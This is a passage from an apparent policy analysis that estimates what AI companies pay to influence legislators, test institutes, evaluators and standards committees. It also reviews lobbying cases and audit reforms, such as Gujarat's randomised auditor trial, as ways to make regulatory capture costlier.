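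Some signs suggest that the threat was not very strong. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had refused to drop an AI transparency bill despite White House pressure, criticised the AI super PACs and won his race for the state senate. Axios concluded from the June primaries that challenging the industry was not politically toxic. But these candidates spoke out, so they are a poor guide to how the threat affected people who might have been afraid to.

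Leading the Future held $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and just over $20 million after the election. It could have kept that money because it had given up on elections or because it wanted a reserve for threats. For open election spending, the strongest of the three explanations is that public attention raised the price. The deterrence explanation is hard to reject because it makes few predictions that an election could test.

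### What votes from 2027 could show

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will provide better evidence. Researchers would need to know what each member had said about AI before August 2025, when Leading the Future started, and then see whose position changed. Checking only whether members who received AI money vote for lighter rules would be misleading, because the networks chose candidates who already agreed with them or seemed likely to.

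Members who plan to retire can help test whether super PACs deter support for strict AI rules, since nobody can threaten their re-election. If they support such rules more often than colleagues with similar records who are running again, fear of the super PACs may be part of the reason. The comparison could miss some of the AI industry's influence, because a retiring member may hope for a job there. It would also help to check whether the same gap appears on issues where no large super PAC is active.

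Only a large effect would be detectable in a single vote. If half of unthreatened members support a strict bill, a researcher would need about 39 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 20 per cent support among threatened members. Detecting a fall to 40 per cent would take almost 390 in each group, but the House has only 435 members. Researchers will therefore have to combine many votes, and even then the same members will appear in each one.

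The bills legislators introduce may be better evidence of deterrence than their votes, because a frightened legislator can avoid a difficult vote by never proposing a bill. Researchers could count how many of the members of Congress and state legislators who sponsored AI safety bills before the New York primary sponsor them again, and compare their rate of repeat sponsorship with that of legislators who sponsored bills on other technologies.

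Tullock's account predicts that legislators will treat visible and obscure decisions differently. Leading the Future's main goal is a national law that overrides state AI rules, and a final vote on one would attract a lot of attention. Members who want to please both voters and the industry could support committee amendments that narrow a bill's definitions or delay its deadlines, then vote for the strict-sounding bill on the floor. If members who received AI money vote like their colleagues on the floor but differently in committee, public attention has probably shifted favours into committee more than it has prevented them.

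## Estimates of what influence over AI oversight costs

No register records what it costs to change an AI overseer's decision, so any estimate has to combine disclosed spending with assumptions. One method is to add up the visible outlay and, where an official would want compensation, the floor price, and then divide by the chance that the attempt changes the result:

cost of a delivered outcome = cost of the attempt ÷ added chance of success

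If a $1 million campaign raises the chance of a favourable decision by 10 percentage points, each extra favourable decision costs $10 million on average. Only the added chance counts, because the firm would have won some decisions without spending anything. This calculation leaves out how much the firm has at stake, which determines whether it would think the attempt worth making.

The cost also depends on what the firm wants. It may want a meeting with somebody who can affect the decision, a delay to a rule or report, a change to the wording of a law, test or finding, or lasting control, meaning that the overseer keeps deciding in its favour for years. Only lasting control clearly amounts to capture. A firm can pay for hundreds of meetings without getting a single clause changed, so the price of a meeting is little help in estimating the price of a changed clause.

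### Federal lobbying in the United States

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). That was hardly more than the $5.8 million that Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported for the same quarter a year earlier. Spending by companies focused on AI is growing faster. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 23 per cent on the second quarter and 61 per cent on the year before.

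Those percentages imply earlier totals well above what other outlets reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives second-quarter spending of $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) gives third-quarter 2025 spending of about $1 million for Anthropic, $1.9 million for Nvidia and $920,000 for OpenAI.

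| Quarter | Three-company total implied by POGO | Total from the other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $4.7 million | $3.8 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.1 million | $4.4 million |

The most likely explanation is double counting. A company with its own lobbyists must include its payments to outside lobbying firms in its quarterly report, and those firms also file their own reports, so adding the two together counts some of the money twice. Anthropic's figures show a gap of this kind. For the last quarter of 2025, Legilist, a site that copies lobbying filings, lists $840,000 in Anthropic's own report, but the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) gives $1.1 million. The lower series also matches a primary document. Anthropic (2026) reported expenses of $1.56 million for the first quarter of 2026,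 and a 26 per cent rise from there gives the $1.97 million in The Next Web's article.

If POGO's third-quarter total is too high by the same proportion as its earlier totals, the three companies spent between $5.4 million and $6.2 million. Their spending would still have risen sharply over the year.

The best-known figure for AI lobbying as a whole is the almost $130 million that Washington lobbying firms received for AI-related work in 2025, from Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. It is too low because it leaves out the reports that companies file for their own lobbyists. Most of the $26.29 million that Meta spent on lobbying that year, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), is therefore probably missing. But the figure also overcounts, because the whole fee may count as AI lobbying even if a report mentions AI along with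 five other subjects, and because the search terms included self-driving cars, augmented reality and the "internet of things". It also covers clients on every side. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found that more than 3,500 federal lobbyists reported work on AI in 2025, for clients in industries that included health care, media and finance.

### Why spending divided by revenue is not a price

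These sums are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its lobbying spending stayed at the second-quarter level, Anthropic spent about $1 on lobbying for every $8,600 of revenue. The Campaign Legal Center reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were each valued at close to $1 trillion, so their lobbying spending is even smaller relative to their valuations.

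Neither ratio measures the price of influence, because no decision before Congress was worth $17 billion a quarter to Anthropic. A firm's stake in a rule is the difference between its profit with the rule and without it. A reporting duty might cost a few million dollars a year, and a ban on a new model might cost billions. The $17 billion is also revenue, not profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter.

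The spending also covers many decisions. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists 25 issues and bills under its first heading alone, including export controls, children's online safety, military procurement, energy infrastructure and the effect of AI on jobs. Divided equally among these items, $1.97 million comes to less than $80,000 each. Several items concern sales to the government, which have little to do with oversight.

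Some of the lobbying was defensive. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026. The company's models went offline and it hurried to negotiate. A firm in that position is lobbying to regain what it had, so its spending is a poor measure of what a new favour costs.

### A legislature

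Meetings are the easiest outcome to price. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. By its figures, the six companies spent about $18.7 million, or $58,000 per lobbyist. If each lobbyist arranged between six and 60 meetings that quarter, a meeting cost roughly $1,000 to $10,000. Part of the money pays for research and drafting, so the true cost is probably towards the lower end.

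Delaying legislation in Congress often costs nothing, since most bills fail anyway. Only 8.4 per cent of the energy proposals in Kang's study became law. Stopping a bill that would otherwise pass is expensive. Kang estimated that $3 million of opposition would cut a bill's chance of passage by about 1.2 percentage points, or $250 million for each bill stopped. Getting a new law passed appears to cost more. Kang estimated that $66,000 of support raised the chance of passage by 0.017 percentage points, or about $390 million for each extra law, and the cost per law rises with spending. Both estimates come from energy policy, and the one for opposition is statistically uncertain.

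Changing a clause in a bill that is already moving should cost less than getting a whole law passed. Suppose a developer spends $80,000 a quarter on the clause, the average per item in the Anthropic example, throughout a two-year Congress, for a total of $640,000. If this raises the chance of success by between 1 and 25 percentage points, the expected cost of the change is between $3 million and $60 million. Kang's results suggest that the cost is closer to $60 million, and may be higher.

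Nobody has credibly estimated what lasting control of Congress would cost, but Meta's spending gives a crude lower limit. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, yet in July 2026 Axios still described it as a frequent target of bipartisan scrutiny over child safety. Spending $26 million a year therefore does not seem to buy control, even for a company with a well-connected chief executive.

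### A government test institute

Even if a testing institute cannot block a model's release, its findings may influence a government that can. According to Axios, government delays held up the launch of OpenAI's latest model in mid-2026. If a developer's revenue was $17 billion a quarter and a new model brought in a tenth of it, a week's delay would cost about $130 million in sales, so a milder finding could be worth a great deal to the developer.

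A developer can easily get the attention of such an institute, because the institute needs its cooperation to test anything before release. Delay can be nearly as cheap for the same reason. A developer spends nothing by taking three extra weeks to provide access, and the institute may not be able to tell obstruction from a busy engineering team.

Changing a finding is harder. Suppose a developer assigns five specialists to work with the institute, at $300,000 each, or $1.5 million a year. Most of their work is useful and legitimate, such as explaining how the model works or correcting a faulty test. If their presence also added a 1 to 10 per cent chance of an unjustifiably mild conclusion, each such conclusion would cost $15 million to $150 million. These percentages are guesses, and no study has measured them for an AI institute.

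Open corruption would probably cost more. If five testers had to agree, and each accepted the $150,000 floor price used earlier, the bribes would total $750,000. But if each tester had a 10 per cent chance of reporting the approach, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one did. If a single report were enough to expose the developer, and exposure would cost it $1 billion, the expected loss would be about $410 million. This would be almost all of the total cost, and it would rise with the number of people who could talk.

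### A private evaluator

In the earlier illustration, the value of an evaluator's reputation set the minimum price for softening a report at $500,000 to $1 million. A developer with $1 billion to lose and a 5 per cent chance of discovery would also face an expected loss of $50 million, so explicit collusion is expensive here too.

A developer can choose a lenient evaluator without colluding with it. Assume an audit costs $1 million and a milder report has a 25 to 50 per cent chance of changing a decision by a customer, insurer or official. The developer then pays an average of $2 million to $4 million per changed decision, though none of that is extra spending if it needs an audit anyway. The estimate applies only where the developer picks and pays the auditor.

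Lasting influence over a single auditor might cost about $5 million a year, assuming that an auditor with an annual income of $10 million would be reluctant to lose a client that provided half of it. The auditor's lenient reports would be of little use to the client once readers stopped trusting the auditor.

### A worked example for a standards committee

Suppose an industry sends ten delegates to a committee that is writing a quality-management standard for AI providers. If each delegate's time costs $300,000 a year, the industry spends $3 million a year.

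How much AI providers would gain from weaker oversight depends on what compliance costs them. In a 2021 study for the European Commission's impact assessment of the AI Act, Renda and colleagues estimated that a provider would spend €193,000 to €330,000 on setting up a quality-management system and €71,400 a year on maintaining it. At the higher setup figure and an assumed $1.15 to the euro, setup and five years of maintenance would cost about $790,000. If a lighter standard cut this by roughly a third, each provider would save about $250,000, and an assumed 1,000 providers would save about $250 million in total.

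| Added chance of a lighter standard | Average cost of each lighter standard | Cost as a share of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $300 million | 120% |
| 5% | $60 million | 24% |
| 10% | $30 million | 12% |
| 25% | $12 million | 4.8% |
| 50% | $6 million | 2.4% |

In every row, an observer would see $3 million spent in pursuit of $250 million. That looks like the Tullock paradox, since the outlay is 1.2 per cent of the stake. Yet the delegates lose the industry money on average in the top row and are a bargain in the bottom one. They break even if they raise the industry's chance of success by 1.2 percentage points. Nobody knows the true increase to within a factor of ten, so the price of influence is equally uncertain.

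In the example, whether the spending is worthwhile also depends on who pays. A single provider would save only $250,000 from the lighter standard, so even if its $3 million raised the chance of getting that standard by 50 percentage points, it would expect only $125,000 back. It would leave the work to a trade association, or send one expert for a few days a month. A large developer might still send ten people if the standard affected more than paperwork costs, such as whether it could sell a product at all.

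For a committee of this kind, an added chance of 5 to 25 per cent seems a reasonable guess for a well-staffed delegation, which puts the cost at $12 million to $60 million. Delay should be much cheaper. The part-time seat described earlier cost €120,000 (about $140,000) over three years. If one persistent objector added a 10 to 50 per cent chance of a serious delay, each delay would cost $280,000 to $1.4 million to obtain, and a 16-month postponement could save one provider several times that.

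### The estimates side by side

The ranges below are rough, and most of their width comes from the assumed chance of success.

| Overseer | Being heard | Delay | Changed clause or finding | Lasting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature (Congress) | $1,000 to $10,000 a meeting | Often nothing; about $250 million for a bill that would otherwise pass | $3 million to $60 million, possibly more | More than $26 million a year, if anyone could buy it |
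| Government test institute | Almost nothing | Almost nothing while access is voluntary | $15 million to $150 million | Unknown |
| Private evaluator chosen by the developer | The ordinary fee | Almost nothing while access is voluntary | $2 million to $4 million | About $5 million a year for one auditor |
| Standards committee | About $50,000 a year | $280,000 to $1.4 million | $12 million to $60 million | Unknown |

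The differences between columns are more trustworthy than the figures. Delay at a test institute or on a standards committee would cost far less than a changed text even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of five. The low figure for private evaluators is also fairly robust, because it depends on the developer's right to choose its evaluator, not on anyone being dishonest. But the ranges for a clause in Congress and a clause in a standard overlap almost completely, so they give no reason to think either is easier to change.

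Every row of the table leaves out several costs. Lobbying reports omit executives' time and most advertising, grants to research groups and work by consultants who never register. Ian Kalin, chief executive of the defence company TurbineOne, told Bloomberg Government that Forbes Tate advises his company on its AI messaging, but Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for it. The table also omits the cost of public anger and the possibility that a rival pays to reverse the result. Including all of these would raise the estimates, though any one developer's costs would be lower if it could share them with other firms.

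### The moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a provision in their tax-and-spending bill that would have blocked enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. Overriding state rules was a dominant subject of AI lobbying that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), and major AI companies wanted a single federal standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* describes the removal as last-minute.

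Nobody disclosed how much of the year's lobbying concerned this provision. If a tenth of the $130 million did, that was $13 million, including some spending by the provision's opponents. Whatever the amount, the industry spent heavily by the standards of Tullock's cases and lost in a nearly unanimous vote.

Any of several sources of opposition could have been enough to defeat the moratorium. State officials of both parties objected to losing their powers, child-safety groups campaigned against it, and musicians feared for state laws that protect their voices from imitation. The companies were also divided, since Anthropic's chief executive publicly opposed the moratorium. It may have come closer to passing than the lopsided final vote suggests, because legislators tend to abandon a measure once it is clearly going to fail.

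One defeat also does little to narrow the estimates. If a proposal had no chance of passing without lobbying, it would be 99 per cent likely to fail if lobbying added a 1 per cent chance, and 50 per cent likely to fail if lobbying added a 50 per cent chance. The provision's failure therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one.

After failing to get the clause, the industry got part of what it wanted from President Trump. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. A president can act without assembling a majority, but an order does not repeal a state law, and the next president can withdraw it. Bloomberg Government notes that a lasting policy would need Congress.

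### Nvidia's chip sales to China

Nvidia had more success in the same year. Its spending on lobbying rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, while American export controls were blocking an estimated $50 billion of sales to China, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The White House relaxed and then reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Congress also left new limits on chip exports out of that year's defence bill.

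Dividing $50 billion by $4.9 million gives a return of about $10,000 per dollar, not far from the sugar industry's $26,000. This estimate has the same faults as the sugar one. The $50 billion is sales, not profit, and Nvidia could not expect to collect all of it, because the government demanded a share of the revenue as a condition and Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying. The calculation also attributes the whole return to registered lobbying, although Nvidia's chief executive spoke to the President directly and the White House was using chip exports in trade talks with China. The administration may simply have accepted Nvidia's argument that a ban would help Chinese chipmakers.

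With that much at stake, spending $4.9 million was worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by even a hundredth of a percentage point. Nvidia's budget therefore doesn't show whether its lobbying decided the matter or made almost no difference.

In these two cases, the number of people who had to agree and the number who objected seem to have mattered more than the sums spent. Nvidia wanted something that one man could grant, and relatively few voters follow chip exports. The moratorium needed a majority in both chambers and threatened groups in every state. This pattern fits the committee models better than it fits any theory in which money alone sets the result. But two cases are too few to establish it, particularly since a change in the President's trade policy would explain Nvidia's success equally well.

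### State safety laws

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to prevent catastrophic harms, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but leaves out the shutdown and audit requirements.

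The opponents of SB 1047 therefore got a year's delay and several changed clauses, but they did not escape regulation. We can't tell how much they spent to get this, because California's lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but not what it spent on each. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how risky their uses were. Academics and prominent Democrats had also criticised the bill, and SB 53 drew on the work of an expert group he had appointed. Industry pressure could have been decisive or just one objection among many.

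Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) found that several large technology companies had increased their spending on AI policy in New York since 2023, and that Anthropic first registered to lobby there in July 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million.

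That concession is small compared with the companies' income. At $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic earns $30 million in about four hours. For a developer this large, what the law requires and whether other states copy it would matter much more than the size of the fine.

In both states a safety law passed despite strong opposition, which is weak evidence against the idea that AI companies can cheaply prevent regulation. The laws are consistent with the estimate that changing a clause is much easier than stopping a law, but they are equally consistent with legislators having softened the bills because the critics were right.

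### Where the comparison with sugar is weakest

The sugar subsidy cost each consumer about $4.40 a year, and few people noticed. AI attracts much more attention. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. A politician who openly helps the AI industry now runs a risk that the sugar industry's political allies in 1985 did not. But people angry about data centres may not notice how a test for dangerous capabilities is worded, so Tullock's cases are a better guide to the cost of influencing a standards committee or a private auditor than to the cost of influencing a well-publicised vote.

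Organised opponents are also better funded than sugar consumers were. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. The recording association's chairman told Bloomberg Government that the administration's position on copyright had moved a long way in his members' favour between May and December. He has an interest in saying so, but his members clearly think the lobbying is worth paying for. No group with comparable commercial interests contests how an institute tests for biological-weapons risk, so opposition is strongest on copyright and weakest on some of the questions that matter most for safety.

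The developers also disagree with one another. POGO reports that some of the companies favour more oversight, though it also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic has argued for strict controls on chip exports, which Nvidia opposes. In Tullock's contest, two rivals that each had $1 billion at stake in export controls would spend $500 million between them. Anthropic and Nvidia together reported spending $3.2 million on all their lobbying in the second quarter of 2026.

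Weak opposition does not easily explain why the industry spends so little on lobbying, since the industry is divided and each side faces a rich opponent. The low spending fits better with the view that an extra dollar of lobbying changes very little. But Anthropic may be motivated more by conviction than by profit, in which case its financial stake could be small and the contest less equal than it looks. Researchers would need to know what each company thought a decision was worth before it was made, and companies have little reason to publish that.

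## Institutional designs that raise the cost of capture

By the rough estimates above, a developer can get a milder report from an evaluator it chooses itself far more cheaply than a milder finding from a government test institute. Much of the gap comes from the rule about who picks the evaluator. Changing that rule stops a developer from playing evaluators off against one another, and it is the reform with the best evidence. Other designs raise the lowest price an official would accept, lower the highest price a firm would pay, or strengthen the firm's opponents.

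### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the state pollution board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. Even so, auditors and people at the plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the pollution readings.

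Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial of a different system, which they ran with the pollution board. The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

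- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, enough to cover an honest audit. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

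Near the end of the trial, the colleges also tested some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

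Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and did not just attract more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This pattern fits the board's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The estimated effect also depends on a few plants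 with extreme readings, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if those readings are capped.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They could not test the four parts separately, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could still win clients by being lenient if assignment were not random, and a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side if there were no repeat tests. The results might fade over time if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

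Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited a plant. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* also mentions double-checking of auditors' work, but describes the new rules as only part of what the trial tested, so the state may not have got the full effect.

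### The same scheme for AI evaluators

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI. Companies would have to pay into a fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would be paid for completing the agreed work, whatever they found. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in a larger market for evaluation.

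Money should not be the main obstacle. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord needed four audits a year at $1 million each, the audits would cost $24 million a year. Repeating a fifth of the work would add $4.8 million, and administration might bring the total to $32 million. That is about $5.3 million per company, an amount Anthropic earned about every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

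Access is harder, because a developer can keep an unreleased model away from inspectors. A law would have to give the assigned evaluator a right to test the model. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the evaluator would write a plan listing the evidence it needed, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. That option would discourage developers from withholding information if regulators and customers counted such a report against the developer.

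Requiring a second organisation to repeat the tests makes secrets harder to protect, because more outsiders see the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, at the developer's offices and under a confidentiality agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. This makes secrets easier to protect, but the evaluators work alongside the people they are judging, and the developers still choose them.

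Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, but Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small, with many ties to the developers' own staff. If there were only three evaluators and all of them also sold a developer other services, choosing one at random would offer little protection. The proposal would therefore bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. A small pool also makes evaluators harder to discipline, because the administrator might be unable to replace one that it removed.

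The repeat tests would need the most adaptation. In Gujarat, a college could measure the same pollutant in the same place with the same equipment. AI evaluators' results depend on their tools and effort, so a fair comparison would require the first evaluator to record its methods in detail. The developer would also have to preserve the exact version of the model.

There would also be few audits to check. A fifth of 24 audits is about five. If 29 per cent of audits were falsely lenient, repeating five would still have an 18 per cent chance of missing every lenient one. Repeating individual tests would work better. If each audit contained 50 tests, a fifth of the total would be 240, and about 70 of those would be false at Gujarat's old rate of 29 per cent.

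Another way to check evaluators is to give them models with known flaws. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, so that they do not know when they are being tested. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes that an independent adjudicator draw and seal the sample of cases for an audit, then use the same sample to score the evaluator. Either method would need somebody to produce convincing test cases and keep them secret from evaluators and developers.

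Even a perfect audit may change little if a bad result has no consequences. The owners of Gujarat's dirtiest plants had reason to fear closure. An AI developer would need to fear a fine, a delayed release or the loss of customers.

### The audit laws of 2026

Several American states passed laws on AI evaluation in 2026, and Illinois went furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

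| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Large developers must have a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | The state can approve evaluators, but no developer has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | The state can approve up to five evaluators in a voluntary pilot |
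| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Would require very large developers to have an assessment by a licensed evaluator every six months |

Illinois's system resembles Gujarat's before the reform: audits are compulsory, but each developer hires its own auditor. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. The ban presumably does not cover ordinary fees, since the developer has to hire an auditor, so an auditor can still lose business by being strict.

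The audits also check whether developers follow their own safety standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A developer could therefore make an audit easier to pass by promising less. The penalties are small too. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

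None of the measures in the table is known to include random assignment or a pooled fund. Illinois could add both before audits begin in 2028. It has already made audits compulsory, which may have been the harder step politically.

### Levies in place of fees

An evaluator that gets half its income from one developer risks losing that income if it annoys the developer. A compulsory levy would remove most of that risk, because the developer would owe the same amount whatever the evaluator found.

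Kalkar and colleagues describe several existing levies. American public companies pay fees that fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects financial auditors. Drug companies have helped fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an expert to review a financial firm at the firm's expense.

These arrangements leave companies some influence. American public companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and the levy funds only the body that checks the auditors' work. Congress has to renew drug fees every five years, and the agency negotiates its commitments with the industry beforehand, so companies regularly get a chance to bargain. An AI levy would have the same weakness if legislators had to renew it often. A permanent levy with a reserve would be safer, though companies could still lobby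 to reduce it.

Voluntary funding gives an overseer even less protection against capture. Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund six years of its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust makes it harder for Meta to punish the board for a single decision, but the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust.

### Pay, later jobs and whistleblowers

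Better pay can raise an official's floor price, because a well-paid official has more to lose. In the earlier illustration, the official had a 5 per cent chance of being caught and would lose $2 million if caught, and the floor was $150,000. Higher pay that doubled the loss to $4 million would raise the floor by $100,000, or by $1 million if the chance of detection were 50 per cent.

Higher pay works best against capture when combined with monitoring. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Paying 100 government testers an extra $100,000 each would cost $10 million a year. The raise would also help a government recruit testers, but they would still earn less than they could at the leading developers.

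A cooling-off period, during which a former official may not work for a firm they oversaw, makes a later job less valuable as a reward. In the earlier example, leniency was worth an expected $110,000 to an official who hoped for five years at a developer. A one-year ban would cut this to $88,000 and a two-year ban to $66,000, so a short ban removes only a small part of the temptation.

A ban also weakens officials' incentive to impress future employers by being strict, as some lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission apparently did. It may also deter good candidates from government work. Paying former officials during the ban would reduce that problem, but it would cost up to about $195,000 a year for each person at the top of the main American civil service pay scale.

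Existing rules are modest. The United States limits lobbying by senior officials for one year after they leave office. The European Union requires former staff to report new jobs for two years and generally bars senior staff from lobbying their former colleagues for one year. These rules do not apply to private evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before an auditor can join a developer and before a developer's former employee can audit it.

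Whistleblower protection costs the public little and raises the chance of detection. In the earlier example, a developer had to corrupt five testers, each with a 10 per cent chance of reporting the approach. If protection raised that to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one report would rise from 41 to 67 per cent. With $1 billion to lose, the developer's expected loss would rise from about $410 million to $670 million.

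Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the Illinois, California and New York laws on the largest AI developers. Illinois requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, monthly updates for the employee who made the report, and quarterly summaries for directors. These protections go further than California's, and New York's law has none. In Europe, the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the act. All these rules mainly help people inside the regulated companies, but a tester at a private evaluator may be the first to learn that a client has asked to suppress a finding.

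Rewards for whistleblowers could make reporting more common. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41 per cent of cases in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of the government money recovered. The industries also differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

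The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in large cases. With the same percentages, a whistleblower would receive at most $900,000 from the maximum Illinois fine of $3 million, which might not make up for losing a career at a leading developer. A €1.5 billion European fine would bring at least €150 million. A reward that large could also attract weak or malicious claims, which somebody would have to pay to investigate.

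### Splitting powers and hiding votes

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) that splitting powers between regulators can make capture harder. Each regulator learns only part of what the firm wants to hide, so the firm gains less by bribing any one of them to stay silent.

Under Laffont and Tirole's rule, a reward for honest reporting must match what the regulator could get from the firm for staying silent. As a simplified example, suppose a firm would lose $10 million if a problem came to light, and half of whatever it offers a regulator is lost in transfer. A single regulator with a 50 per cent chance of finding the problem then needs a $5 million reward to report it. If a second regulator has its own 50 per cent chance of finding the problem, silence from either is worth only $5 million to the firm,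 because the other may still report it. A $2.5 million reward is then enough for each. The expected cost to the public is $2.5 million in both cases, but the chance that somebody reports the problem rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

The benefit of having two regulators disappears if they agree to stay silent. The British and American AI institutes have tested some models jointly, which lets them share expertise. Separate reports would protect better against capture, because neither institute could be sure what the other would publish.

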